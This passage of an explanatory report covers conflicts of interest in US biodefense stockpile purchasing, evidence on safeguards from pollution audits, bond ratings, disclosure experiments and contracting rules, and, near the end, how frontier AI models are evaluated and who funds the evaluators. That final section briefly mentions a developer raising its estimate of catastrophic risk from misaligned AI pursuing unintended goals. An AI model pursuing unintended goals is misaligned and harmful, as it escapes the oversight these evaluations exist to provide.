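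AV7909 had no license, so the government could stockpile it only under the emergency authority Congress created in 2004. That authority covers only products with no adequate approved alternative, and BioThrax was already approved. The same rule had been a problem for VaxGen in 2006. Emergent told investors there was "considerable uncertainty" about whether AV7909 met the requirements. In July 2019 the government committed to buying millions of doses anyway and said it would stop funding the competitors. Bright's agency, BARDA, handled the details, but Kadlec said the final decision was his own.

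Kadlec said he did not want to keep paying for research on other vaccines when Emergent's was closer to completion, and he expected that moving from three doses to two would free money for unmet needs. The first is a normal reason to choose a supplier, though acting on it ended the government's best chance of having more than one. The second is weaker, because government researchers had already found that two doses of BioThrax worked about as well as three. HHS might have saved much of that money by seeking approval for a shorter course of BioThrax. Using fewer doses of a new vaccine also saves money only if the price per dose does not rise enough to offset the reduction.

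### The masks that nobody bought

In 2015 the government approved a plan to stockpile tens of millions of N95 respirators, masks that filter out airborne particles. Experts had proposed them to cover the first months of an outbreak, until US factories could increase production. But officials were to buy the masks only with money left over from higher-priority items, and there was never any left. The government also had not replaced the N95s it handed out during the 2009 pandemic. When American Medical Depot offered the stockpile a reusable mask in 2016, officials were interested but said they had no money, according to a former executive of the company. Between approving the N95 plan and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the government bought nearly $1 billion of anthrax vaccine from Emergent.

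Kadlec said he used the mask recommendation to raise the alarm as early as 2018. The White House budget office refused his request for more money, and he was unwilling to buy less anthrax vaccine to pay for masks. "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s," he said after leaving office. His office nevertheless awarded Emergent about $3 billion in long-term contracts in the months before the pandemic. DeLorenzo answered that Emergent had long called for more spending on all threats, and that it would be wrong to choose one over another. Officials with a fixed budget have to choose, however, so that position suits a company whose product already has the largest share.

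The vaccine was only one reason for the shortage. More than half of the stockpile's budget went to other things, and officials did not buy the masks with that money either. The White House and Congress could also have funded both the vaccine and the masks. But the masks would have cost little compared with the vaccine contracts. At a dollar each, 50 million masks would have cost $50 million, half as much as the 2016 rescue.

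When the coronavirus arrived in 2020, the stockpile held 12 million N95s. That year the government spent more than $370 million on Emergent's anthrax vaccines, the most in the company's history. Asked in April whether the pandemic might interrupt those sales, Robert Kramer, by then Emergent's chief executive, told analysts, "It's pretty much business as usual."

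## The stockpile after the pandemic, 2020 to 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic exposed how much of the stockpile's money had gone to anthrax and smallpox. From fiscal year 2015 through 2021, HHS committed nearly $5 billion of its regular stockpile funding to countermeasures, mostly for those two diseases, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). The stockpile held no testing supplies before the pandemic. In 2020 and 2021 alone, HHS committed another $6.1 billion in pandemic relief money, mostly for ventilators and protective equipment.

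GAO also found that the annual stockpile review, in which interagency experts recommended quantities, had stopped during a reorganization of the PHEMCE, the group whose authority Kadlec had reduced. For fiscal years 2020 through 2022, HHS relied on old reviews and its own discretion. GAO does not accuse any supplier of exploiting the gap, but a company can more easily argue for a larger order when officials have no current recommendation to compare with its request.

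### The Baltimore factory

In May 2020 HHS awarded Emergent $628 million, without competitive bidding, mainly to reserve factory space for Covid-19 vaccines and drugs. A New York Times investigation from mid-2021, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the company's main Baltimore plant had never won approval to mass-produce anything. The plant was nevertheless supposed to make vaccines for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Workers contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with an ingredient of the AstraZeneca one. Officials halted production, and by June 2021 some 75 million doses were unusable.

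The government agreed to pay Emergent $542 million for space at three plants, whether or not they produced anything, and two of them were mostly idle. Unlike VaxGen's contract, this one left taxpayers with almost all the risk. Emergent's board approved nearly $8 million in bonuses for five executives after a record year. A competitor, Ology Bioservices, later agreed to bottle drugs for $6.83 a vial, compared with $9.03 to $18.40 on Emergent's existing lines.

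Emergent and HHS replied that the fees matched what commercial customers would have paid for the space. HHS added that Ology was cheaper partly because it could fill larger batches. Paying for spare capacity was reasonable in May 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would work, and the government paid at least one other company for capacity it turned out not to need. But the uncertainty about vaccines does not explain why officials relied so heavily on an unproven plant. Kadlec, who had once consulted for Emergent, approved the deal but said he had not negotiated it.

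The government and Emergent ended the contract in November 2021. The following May, investigators for two House panels reported that the company's manufacturing failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses. Nobody had exaggerated the threat this time, but as with BioPort and VaxGen, the serious mistake was overestimating the seller's ability to deliver.

The White House had already announced its own audit of the stockpile and moved a planned meeting away from the Baltimore plant in March 2021, after The New York Times described Emergent's anthrax lobbying (Buntz, 2021, *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*). Emergent called the Times article "misleading" and stressed that its vaccine could reduce the risk of an attack. The White House does not appear to have published the audit's findings.

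### Advice on who should have a say

The most thorough advice on setting requirements came from the National Academies' *Ensuring an Effective Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise* (2021). The National Academies disclosed that the report was sponsored by ASPR, the HHS office that leads the PHEMCE and runs the stockpile. The committee also included a member from the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. It still criticized its sponsor, listing investments made without full transparency among the stockpile's possible failures.

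The committee wanted the PHEMCE to weigh the probability of each threat, its potential impact and the expected return on countermeasures, which are roughly the three terms of p × L × r. It also wanted a transparent process that avoided conflicts of interest and "undue political or commercial influence." But none of its 11 numbered recommendations dealt mainly with conflicts. The sixth called for an advisory committee that would include private companies and whose advice would be "considered seriously in all major decisions."

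There is a case for such a committee because manufacturers know what their factories can do, and recorded meetings are easier to scrutinize than the private calls that preceded Emergent's 2016 rescue. But the recommendation does not cover whether members should stay out of decisions about their own products.

Emergent BioSolutions took up the idea in its *PAHPA Position Paper* (2023), written for Congress. The paper cites the National Academies in favor of a formal role for industry but leaves out their warning about commercial influence. The company wanted officials to decide stockpile requirements "in concert with the advisory committee," partly to preserve manufacturing capacity, which has nothing to do with how likely an attack is. It also asked for Congress to see more of the secret threat assessments behind the requirements. This would let more people check the assessments, although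 Emergent also lobbies Congress.

PHEMCE does not appear to have a separate advisory committee as of late 2026. HHS does have the older National Biodefense Science Board, on which Siga's chief executive once sat. In *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026), ASPR invited applications for the board's 13 seats, which represent the drug, biotechnology and device industries along with doctors, academics and others.

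The other ten recommendations have a mixed or unclear record:

- The first asked HHS to reaffirm the PHEMCE's mandate. HHS has done so in effect, since ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) calls it the government's central coordinating body for countermeasures.
- The third asked for a strategy and multiyear budget that partners could use for planning. HHS has done this in part. The law requires a new budget plan every year by March 15, but the July 2026 edition was the first since March 2024.
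- The ninth asked for an independent study of the stockpile's failures during Covid-19. The PHEMCE does not appear to have commissioned one, though HHS's inspector general reviewed the subject.
- HHS has not published a clear account of its progress on the remaining seven, which covered general goals, performance measures, a data system, communication, partners' roles, global cooperation and legal barriers.

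The inspector general's report, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*, recommended that ASPR rely less on foreign supply chains, write a strategic plan, seek more money and restore the annual reviews. The report's public listing marks all four as open, although ASPR has resumed the reviews.

GAO publicly reports that all three of its 2022 recommendations have been implemented. New procedures in June 2024 set out how the reviews should work and which agencies take part. Reviews sent to Congress in 2023 and 2024 ranked the gaps between the stock on hand and the recommended quantities. The remaining recommendation addressed BARDA officials' stake in the products they had funded. It called for products to receive equal consideration whether or not BARDA paid to develop them, which the 2024 procedures now require.

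A written rule may not stop officials from favoring such products. In ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), officials argue for more stockpile money partly because products without commercial buyers "may be lost," along with the government's investment in them. But the money already spent on a product is not evidence that it is worth buying today.

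In a later report, from May 2024, GAO asked ASPR and the CDC to define their roles in running the stockpile, and they did so in July 2025. Defined roles may help states in an emergency, but they don't change anyone's reasons for buying more or less vaccine.

### How Emergent describes the threat now

In July 2026 Emergent BioSolutions published *Bridging the Gap*, a white paper addressed to "Allied governments," mainly in Europe and North America. The paper describes biological attacks as an increasingly credible risk and opens with two recent incidents. Ukraine's military had accused Russian forces of leaving anthrax-infected cattle carcasses near water supplies, and Polish security officials had reported that someone deliberately placed a boar infected with African swine fever in a pork-producing area.

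Both incidents are weak evidence of the need for a large stockpile of anthrax vaccine. The first is an accusation by one side in a war, and an infected carcass endangers far fewer people than spores released over a city. African swine fever does not infect humans. The white paper's better evidence comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the British government, neither of which sells vaccines. According to Emergent's summary, both concluded in 2025 that political instability or weakening norms, combined with spreading technology, were increasing the danger. Their conclusions support the claim that the risk is rising, but Emergent cites no estimate of how likely an attack is.

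In most of the white paper, Emergent argues that factories cannot increase production quickly enough after an attack. It says that tripling output usually takes years, that hiring alone takes 8 to 12 months, and that vials and other supplies take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Emergent concludes that governments should keep large reserves and buy steadily so that production lines stay open. The argument is plausible, and Emergent knows more about making anthrax vaccine than almost anyone. But many of these figures come from "internal data on file," and a buyer would need to see the data before relying on them. If restarting production takes years, that is also a reason to pay for a second factory.

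Emergent BioSolutions' web page *Protecting People Worldwide from Biological Threats* appeals to opinion instead. It reports a survey in which 73% of "policy opinion leaders" thought a biological attack would be easier to carry out than a nuclear one, 46% thought it more likely, and 65% thought a biological attack in the United States was becoming more likely. Emergent gives no sample size, date or method. Even a well-run survey would show only what influential people believe, and a biological attack could be more likely than a nuclear one and still be very unlikely.

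The white paper does not mention AI and says only that advances in the life sciences are "lowering barriers to entry for misuse." When Emergent announced a new vaccine order to investors in September 2026, it likewise cited anthrax's potential use in bioterrorism and made no argument about AI. Some newer startups backed by AI developers do make one, but Emergent has recently based its case on older threats and on how long vaccines take to make.

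Official descriptions of the threat are not much more precise. In its August 2026 account of the PHEMCE, ASPR says the group prepares for "highly unlikely events," but also that the "worst day" will "inevitably" come. Both can be true over a long enough period, but neither helps anyone decide how many doses to buy. The July budget is more informative about priorities because it reports that the PHEMCE's own analyses rank emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections highest, not anthrax.

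### What the government buys in 2026

ASPR sets the type and quantity of each product in consultation with the PHEMCE, whose members all come from federal bodies. The Department of Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to identify deliberate threats. Companies have no formal vote at either stage.

Congress has not renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which authorizes much of this system. Many of its provisions expired in September 2023, and Congress extended several only to September 30, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a renewal bill on November 24, 2026, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The annual budget still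 funds purchases, with $1 billion for the stockpile and $850 million for Project BioShield in fiscal year 2026, according to an operating plan from ASPR (2026).

The civilian anthrax vaccine is now CYFENDUS, Emergent's brand name for AV7909. The FDA approved it in July 2023 for use with antibiotics after exposure, which settled the doubt about whether the government could lawfully stockpile it. Emergent received a $30 million order in September 2025. HHS ordered another $24 million worth in August 2026, according to Emergent BioSolutions' *Form 8-K* (2026). The price and the number of doses are hidden in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two-dose vaccine has saved the money Kadlec expected. The military ordered up to $21.5 million of the older BioThrax in 2026.

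ASPR plans to spend $30 million a year on CYFENDUS through fiscal year 2029, less than a seventh of what the government spent on anthrax vaccine in an average year from 2010 through 2018. ASPR says it scaled back its earlier estimate, meant to cover the full requirement, because that estimate did not match past funding or existing manufacturing levels. It does not say that an attack has become less likely or that the country needs fewer doses, so officials appear to have cut planned spending without publicly revising the threat estimate.

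Emergent still has no competitor in anthrax vaccines. The budget names no other anthrax vaccine for purchase or in development, and its listed vaccine trials test a freeze-dried form of CYFENDUS and different doses of the liquid form. Emergent also owns raxibacumab, the antitoxin that Human Genome Sciences developed while Danzig sat on its board. Smaller orders reduce what Emergent can currently earn from a high estimate of the anthrax threat, but any increase in vaccine purchases would still go to the company. If Emergent warned that it could close a production line, smaller orders may also make that warning more believable.

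Officials have an incentive to produce high estimates too, because their budgets depend on them. The July plan estimates the need for all countermeasures at $66.9 billion over five years, "without regard to competing priorities," and projects a $33.5 billion shortfall if funding stays flat. BARDA's funding would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that Prashant Yadav, an expert on countermeasure purchasing at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the document lacked a cohesive plan. Part of the shortfall comes from using the president's request of $750 million for the stockpile in 2026 as the baseline. Using the $1 billion in ASPR's operating plan instead reduces the stockpile's share of the shortfall from $4.2 billion to about $3.5 billion.

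Sellers can then cite the official figures. In *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, asked for $1.588 billion for the stockpile, exactly the amount in the government's previous plan. It repeated the figure for 2027. For BARDA's research and development, however, the coalition asked for only $1.4 billion in 2026, much less than the $8.9 billion officials estimated the country needed.

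Most reforms since 2020 have clarified who does what or restored reviews that should never have stopped. The reviews give Congress better information, but they compare the stock with the requirement, so if the requirement were too high, an adequate stock would look like a shortage. The equal-treatment rule targets a conflict of interest inside the government, though it depends on officials to police themselves. Only the cut in planned vaccine spending has clearly changed how much money is at stake for Emergent, and Congress or HHS could reverse it in one budget year.

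## Safeguards tested in auditing, credit rating and contracting

The biodefense cases can't show which safeguards work, because each purchase happened once and officials often changed several things together. Researchers have learned more from other markets where people sell judgments, such as pollution audits, bond ratings and company audits. Customers in those markets usually want reassurance, so the common error is understating risks rather than exaggerating them. As in biodefense, the problem arises because assessors can earn more from one answer than another.

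### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and an auditing firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the average fee of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) was well below the cost of taking the measurements. Auditors apparently often skipped some measurements and reported numbers for them anyway.

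Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years with the regulator's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
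- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A one-in-five chance of a re-check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If each plant had that chance, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would face an 89% chance of at least one re-check.

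At the plants left under the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of the plants just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, while the re-checks put only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they had no client to please. This suggests that the payment system did more to cause the false reports than any shortage of honest auditors.

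The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, which risked the most from an accurate report. Penalties could be severe. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. False reporting continued, however. Auditors at the treated plants placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

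Every treated plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor. Re-checks alone would be weak if a reputation for leniency still brought in business. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to measure anything. The accuracy bonuses seem to have helped in their own right, but the evidence for that does not come from the experiment's randomization.

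Re-checks worked in Gujarat because someone could measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure the yearly chance of an anthrax attack (p) that way. In the formula p × L × r, re-checks are most useful for r, since an outsider can test what VaxGen and BioPort misjudged, such as whether a vaccine stays stable in storage or how much a factory can release. For p, a government could still choose the experts at random and pay them from a central fund, but it could not use re-checks to expose wrong estimates.

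In some dangerous industries, public bodies do much of the assessment themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues written to inform AI audits, compared nine auditing systems and found more direct public involvement where the risks were severe and hard to verify, as in aviation safety and nuclear plant cybersecurity. The comparison describes what governments do but does not measure how well it works.

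### Who pays for a bond rating

A bond rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard and Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done the same four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

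While investors paid Standard and Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After issuers began paying instead, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy cannot explain the increase, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings. The increase appeared only where the conflict was greater, among bonds that probably brought larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category. An increase of that size saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

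This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, since Standard and Poor's chose when to switch and may have changed other practices too. But another change could explain the result only if it raised ratings just for the bonds with more at stake, which seems unlikely. A more serious limit is that the study compares the ratings with another agency's ratings instead of with actual defaults. It therefore shows that ratings moved in the new payer's favor, but not which ratings were more accurate.

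Investors can also want a generous rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some institutions hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets those investors hold less capital against a high-yielding bond. In biodefense, if HHS pays for an assessment, the seller has no influence over the fee, but HHS still has a budgetary interest in a high estimate.

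Separating the people who judge from the people who sell may help even inside one company. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged collateralized debt obligations (securities built from bundles of loans) more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them.

### Telling people about the conflict

Disclosure is the cheapest and most popular safeguard. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. It is supposed to let people discount what a conflicted source tells them.

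In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Their experiment resembles threat inflation more closely than the studies of auditors do, because the conflicted advisers earned more when other people's estimates were too high. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The subjects were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. The estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

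The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who were paid for their estimator's accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested an average of $20.16 when the estimator didn't know how they were paid, and $24.16 when a note under the suggestion disclosed it. Each adviser also recorded a private best guess, so Cain could measure deliberate exaggeration, which was $3.32 without disclosure and more than $7 with it.

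Cain and colleagues give two explanations. Advisers who expect a warned listener to discount their figure may raise it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Listeners, however, do not discount enough. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students guessed the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

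Students guessing at coins for small sums, with advisers they would never meet, are in a very different situation from officials buying vaccines. Later experiments have given mixed evidence on how general the result is. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a version in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still worsen the problem and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A government with only one vaccine supplier lacks the protection of competition. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge experiments in which feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the argument applies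 well to threat estimates, because an expert who sincerely overestimates a danger doesn't appear to be lying.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that it helped listeners to see biased advice directly beside unbiased advice. An official could make that comparison by commissioning a second estimate from someone with nothing to sell. The experiments tested disclosure only to the person receiving the advice, not to an official who could reassign the work. Disclosure to such an official might have done more good than the endnote in which Danzig reported his directorship.

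### Company auditors after Enron

Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after revealing that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not exposed the errors. As Cain recounts, auditing firms often sold consulting services to the companies they audited, and by 2000 many earned more from consulting than from auditing. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose both kinds of business.

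Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial information systems. It required the partner leading an audit to hand over the client after five years, and had a committee of independent directors, instead of management, choose the auditor. It also set up a nonprofit board to decide who may audit public companies, and to inspect and fine those auditors. The board had to inspect the largest auditing firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

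The audited company still pays its auditor, and it can keep the same firm indefinitely as long as the partners change. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, testified in favor of making companies change firms, but Congress did not require it. The researchers wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered third-party auditors' incentives.

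The Act is hard to evaluate because it applied to all US public companies at about the same time, leaving no comparable group outside it. Some of the better evidence is about inspection. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared US-listed companies' foreign auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors who could be inspected warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, but the result fits the experience with re-checks in Gujarat.

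The case for banning auditors from selling other services is less settled. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. That year Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no sign that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a troubled client might fail. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China and found in 2014 that auditors corrected clients' accounts more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first. A partner who knows that someone else will soon read the files has reason to be careful. But a new auditor is little help if the client can choose another lenient one. Gujarat had a three-year limit for whole auditing firms, and false reports about plants were common anyway.

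### Contractors that write the specification

US purchasing rules address the step at which an official's estimate becomes a description of what to buy. *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of contracting rules, aims to keep conflicting roles from biasing a contractor's judgment and to prevent unfair advantages in bidding. Case law has sorted the conflicts into three types:

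- Unequal access to information arises when a bidder has nonpublic government information that could help it win and that its rivals lack.
- Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirement or selection criteria for another contract and could tilt them toward itself.
- Impaired objectivity arises when a contractor has a financial or other reason to give advice that is not impartial, for instance because it would be evaluating its own products.

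The main protection against biased ground rules is to bar companies from supplying what they have specified. A company that writes the complete specifications for a competitive purchase of an existing type of product may not supply that product for a reasonable time, at least until the end of the first production contract. In one official example, a company defines the performance an agency will require of a rocket fuel that the company did not develop. The company cannot then win the contract to develop or produce the fuel.

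The exceptions are broad. A company may supply a product it developed itself, because the regulation treats a developer's head start as unavoidable and not unfair. The bar on firms that help write a work statement (the description of the job in a contract) does not apply if the firm is the only source or if more than one contractor helped write the statement. Companies may also answer government requests for data about their own products, and industry representatives may help with specifications under government supervision. An agency head can waive the rules in writing.

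These exceptions would probably have covered much of what happened in biodefense. Emergent developed its later anthrax vaccine and was the only licensed supplier of the earlier one. The companies that told HHS in 2003 that its vaccine timeline was achievable did so at the government's request. The bar also doesn't protect the threat estimate itself, because it applies only to material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement, and a warning about anthrax usually passes through several committees before anyone drafts a contract.

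Agencies proposed a rewrite of the rules in 2011 and withdrew it ten years later. In December 2022, Congress ordered clearer rules, including definitions of the three types of conflict. The agencies tried again in January 2025 with the Federal Register notice *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025). Bidders would have had to disclose relevant conflicts when the work might create one, and contractors would have had to report any that arose later. The notice also gave examples of consultants who work for both a regulator and a company it regulates. The proposal was looser than the existing rules in one respect, since it let officials accept a contractor's impaired objectivity if they judged the risk manageable and the expected benefit greater.

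That proposal stalled when the Trump administration began a wider overhaul of the regulation in April 2025. The overhaul did not adopt the January changes, and the council that writes the regulation plans to issue a policy on them later, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025) compares the old and new texts and shows that the rule barring contractors from supplying what they have specified survived almost word for word. The General Services Administration, a major federal purchasing agency, told its staff to start using the new text on November 3, 2025. Its memorandum, Koses's *Supplement to Certain GSA Implementing Deviations in Support of Executive Order 14275*, describes the changes to the conflict rules as plain-language edits.

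Such instructions are a stopgap until the government amends the regulation. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists the rules proposed on June 23, 2026, and the part containing the conflict rules is not among them. The White House budget office said that month that two more packages would cover the rest of the regulation (OMB, 2026). The bar therefore remains largely unchanged, and the overhaul still lacks the clearer definitions that Congress ordered in 2022. In the January 2025 notice, the government predicted fairer competition and lower costs but gave no measurement of whether the existing rules had made contractors' advice less biased.

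### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and random re-checks, with accuracy bonuses added later | Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks | In the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and pollution fell too | Strong for the package where someone can measure the truth; weak for each part alone |
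| Payment by the users of a judgment | Who pays | Jiang and colleagues found that ratings rose after issuers began to pay; Fazeli found that investors' money can also bias ratings | Moderate that the payer matters; weak that users are neutral |
| Outside inspection of auditors | Who re-checks | Lamoreaux found more warnings from auditors open to inspection | Moderate |
| Rotation of audit partners | Who does the audit and who sees the files next | Lennox, Wu and Zhang found more corrections around the handover | Limited |
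| Ban on selling other services to audit clients | How much the client can pay the auditor | Studies of fees before the ban disagree | Mixed |
| Disclosure to the person receiving advice | Who sees the conflict | Cain and colleagues found that it increased exaggeration; later experiments disagree on when it helps | Good that it can fail in a laboratory; uncertain elsewhere |
| Unbiased advice shown beside biased advice | Who else advises, and what the listener sees | Cain and colleagues found that it helped listeners discount | Limited to the laboratory |
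| Bar on supplying what one has specified | Who may write the requirement and then sell the product | The reasoning behind *Subpart 9.5*, with no measured effect on bias | Untested |

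## Who tests frontier AI models and who pays for the tests, 2022 to 2026

In biodefense, government officials make the final estimate of a threat, however much they rely on sellers. The company that builds a frontier AI model, one of the most capable, usually estimates the threat itself. Its staff decide what would count as dangerous, run most of the tests and write up the results. Outside evaluators have tested some models since 2022, when the group now called METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit. These evaluators need a developer's permission to check its work, and some accept money from it.

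### How a developer judges its own model

A developer first sets a danger threshold, an ability that would oblige it to add safeguards or hold a model back. That ability might be giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or doing much of the work of the company's own AI researchers. Testers inside or outside the company then look for the ability. They might give the model difficult laboratory questions, have experts try to get forbidden instructions from it, or have it work alone on a long programming task. The developer compares the results with the threshold, decides whether to release the model, and summarizes the tests in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which include some unreleased models.

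Crossing a risk threshold costs a developer money through stronger security, a delayed release or lost customers. The developer therefore gains from understating the risk of its own model, even if it may also gain from warning about AI in general. It can do this without falsifying anything, by setting the threshold high, wording it vaguely or leaving an awkward test out of the system card. Its testers can also stop early and miss an ability that more thorough testing might have found.

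Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A revision can be sensible, for instance if testers find that nobody can measure the old threshold. But the same company sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, which is the kind of wide discretion that Thompson thinks makes a conflict of interest worse.

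Written policies do little to limit that discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 90% for promising to share results with the public, the government and the company's board, but only 50% on replication, because the policy did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

Self-assessment can still reveal unwelcome facts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended) from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for about eleven months. A developer that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left both out.

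### Who ran the tests

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

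The researchers also found that the funding came from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Concentration alone is weak evidence of bias, because few donors take an interest in a small technical field and they would not be expected to give at random. But it means a handful of funders could decide which dangers outsiders look for. The count gives a brief test the same weight as a long one, and it covers only what evaluators and funders chose to disclose, so undisclosed payments would make the field look more independent than it is.

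Evaluation reports seldom mention such payments. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies. They gave each report zero, one or two points on each of nine aspects of reporting, such as the scope of the tests and their limitations. The lowest average, 0.15 points, was for integrity, which covers how evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only three reports, all by developers, gave any such details, and even those mostly described arrangements with the people who supplied human scores for comparison. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes scored zero on integrity.

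Staufer and colleagues graded what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the tests, and their sample was small. An evaluator can also disclose its funding outside the report, as METR does on its website. But an official who read only the report wouldn't see that disclosure, much as officials who attended Danzig's seminars didn't see the endnote about his directorship.

### Where evaluators get their money

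*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the field has only a few specialized private evaluators, and names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. A small number of government bodies work alongside them, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. Its rule on employee gifts used to be less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in a forum post that METR would consider such gifts if the employees were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts significant free use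 of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

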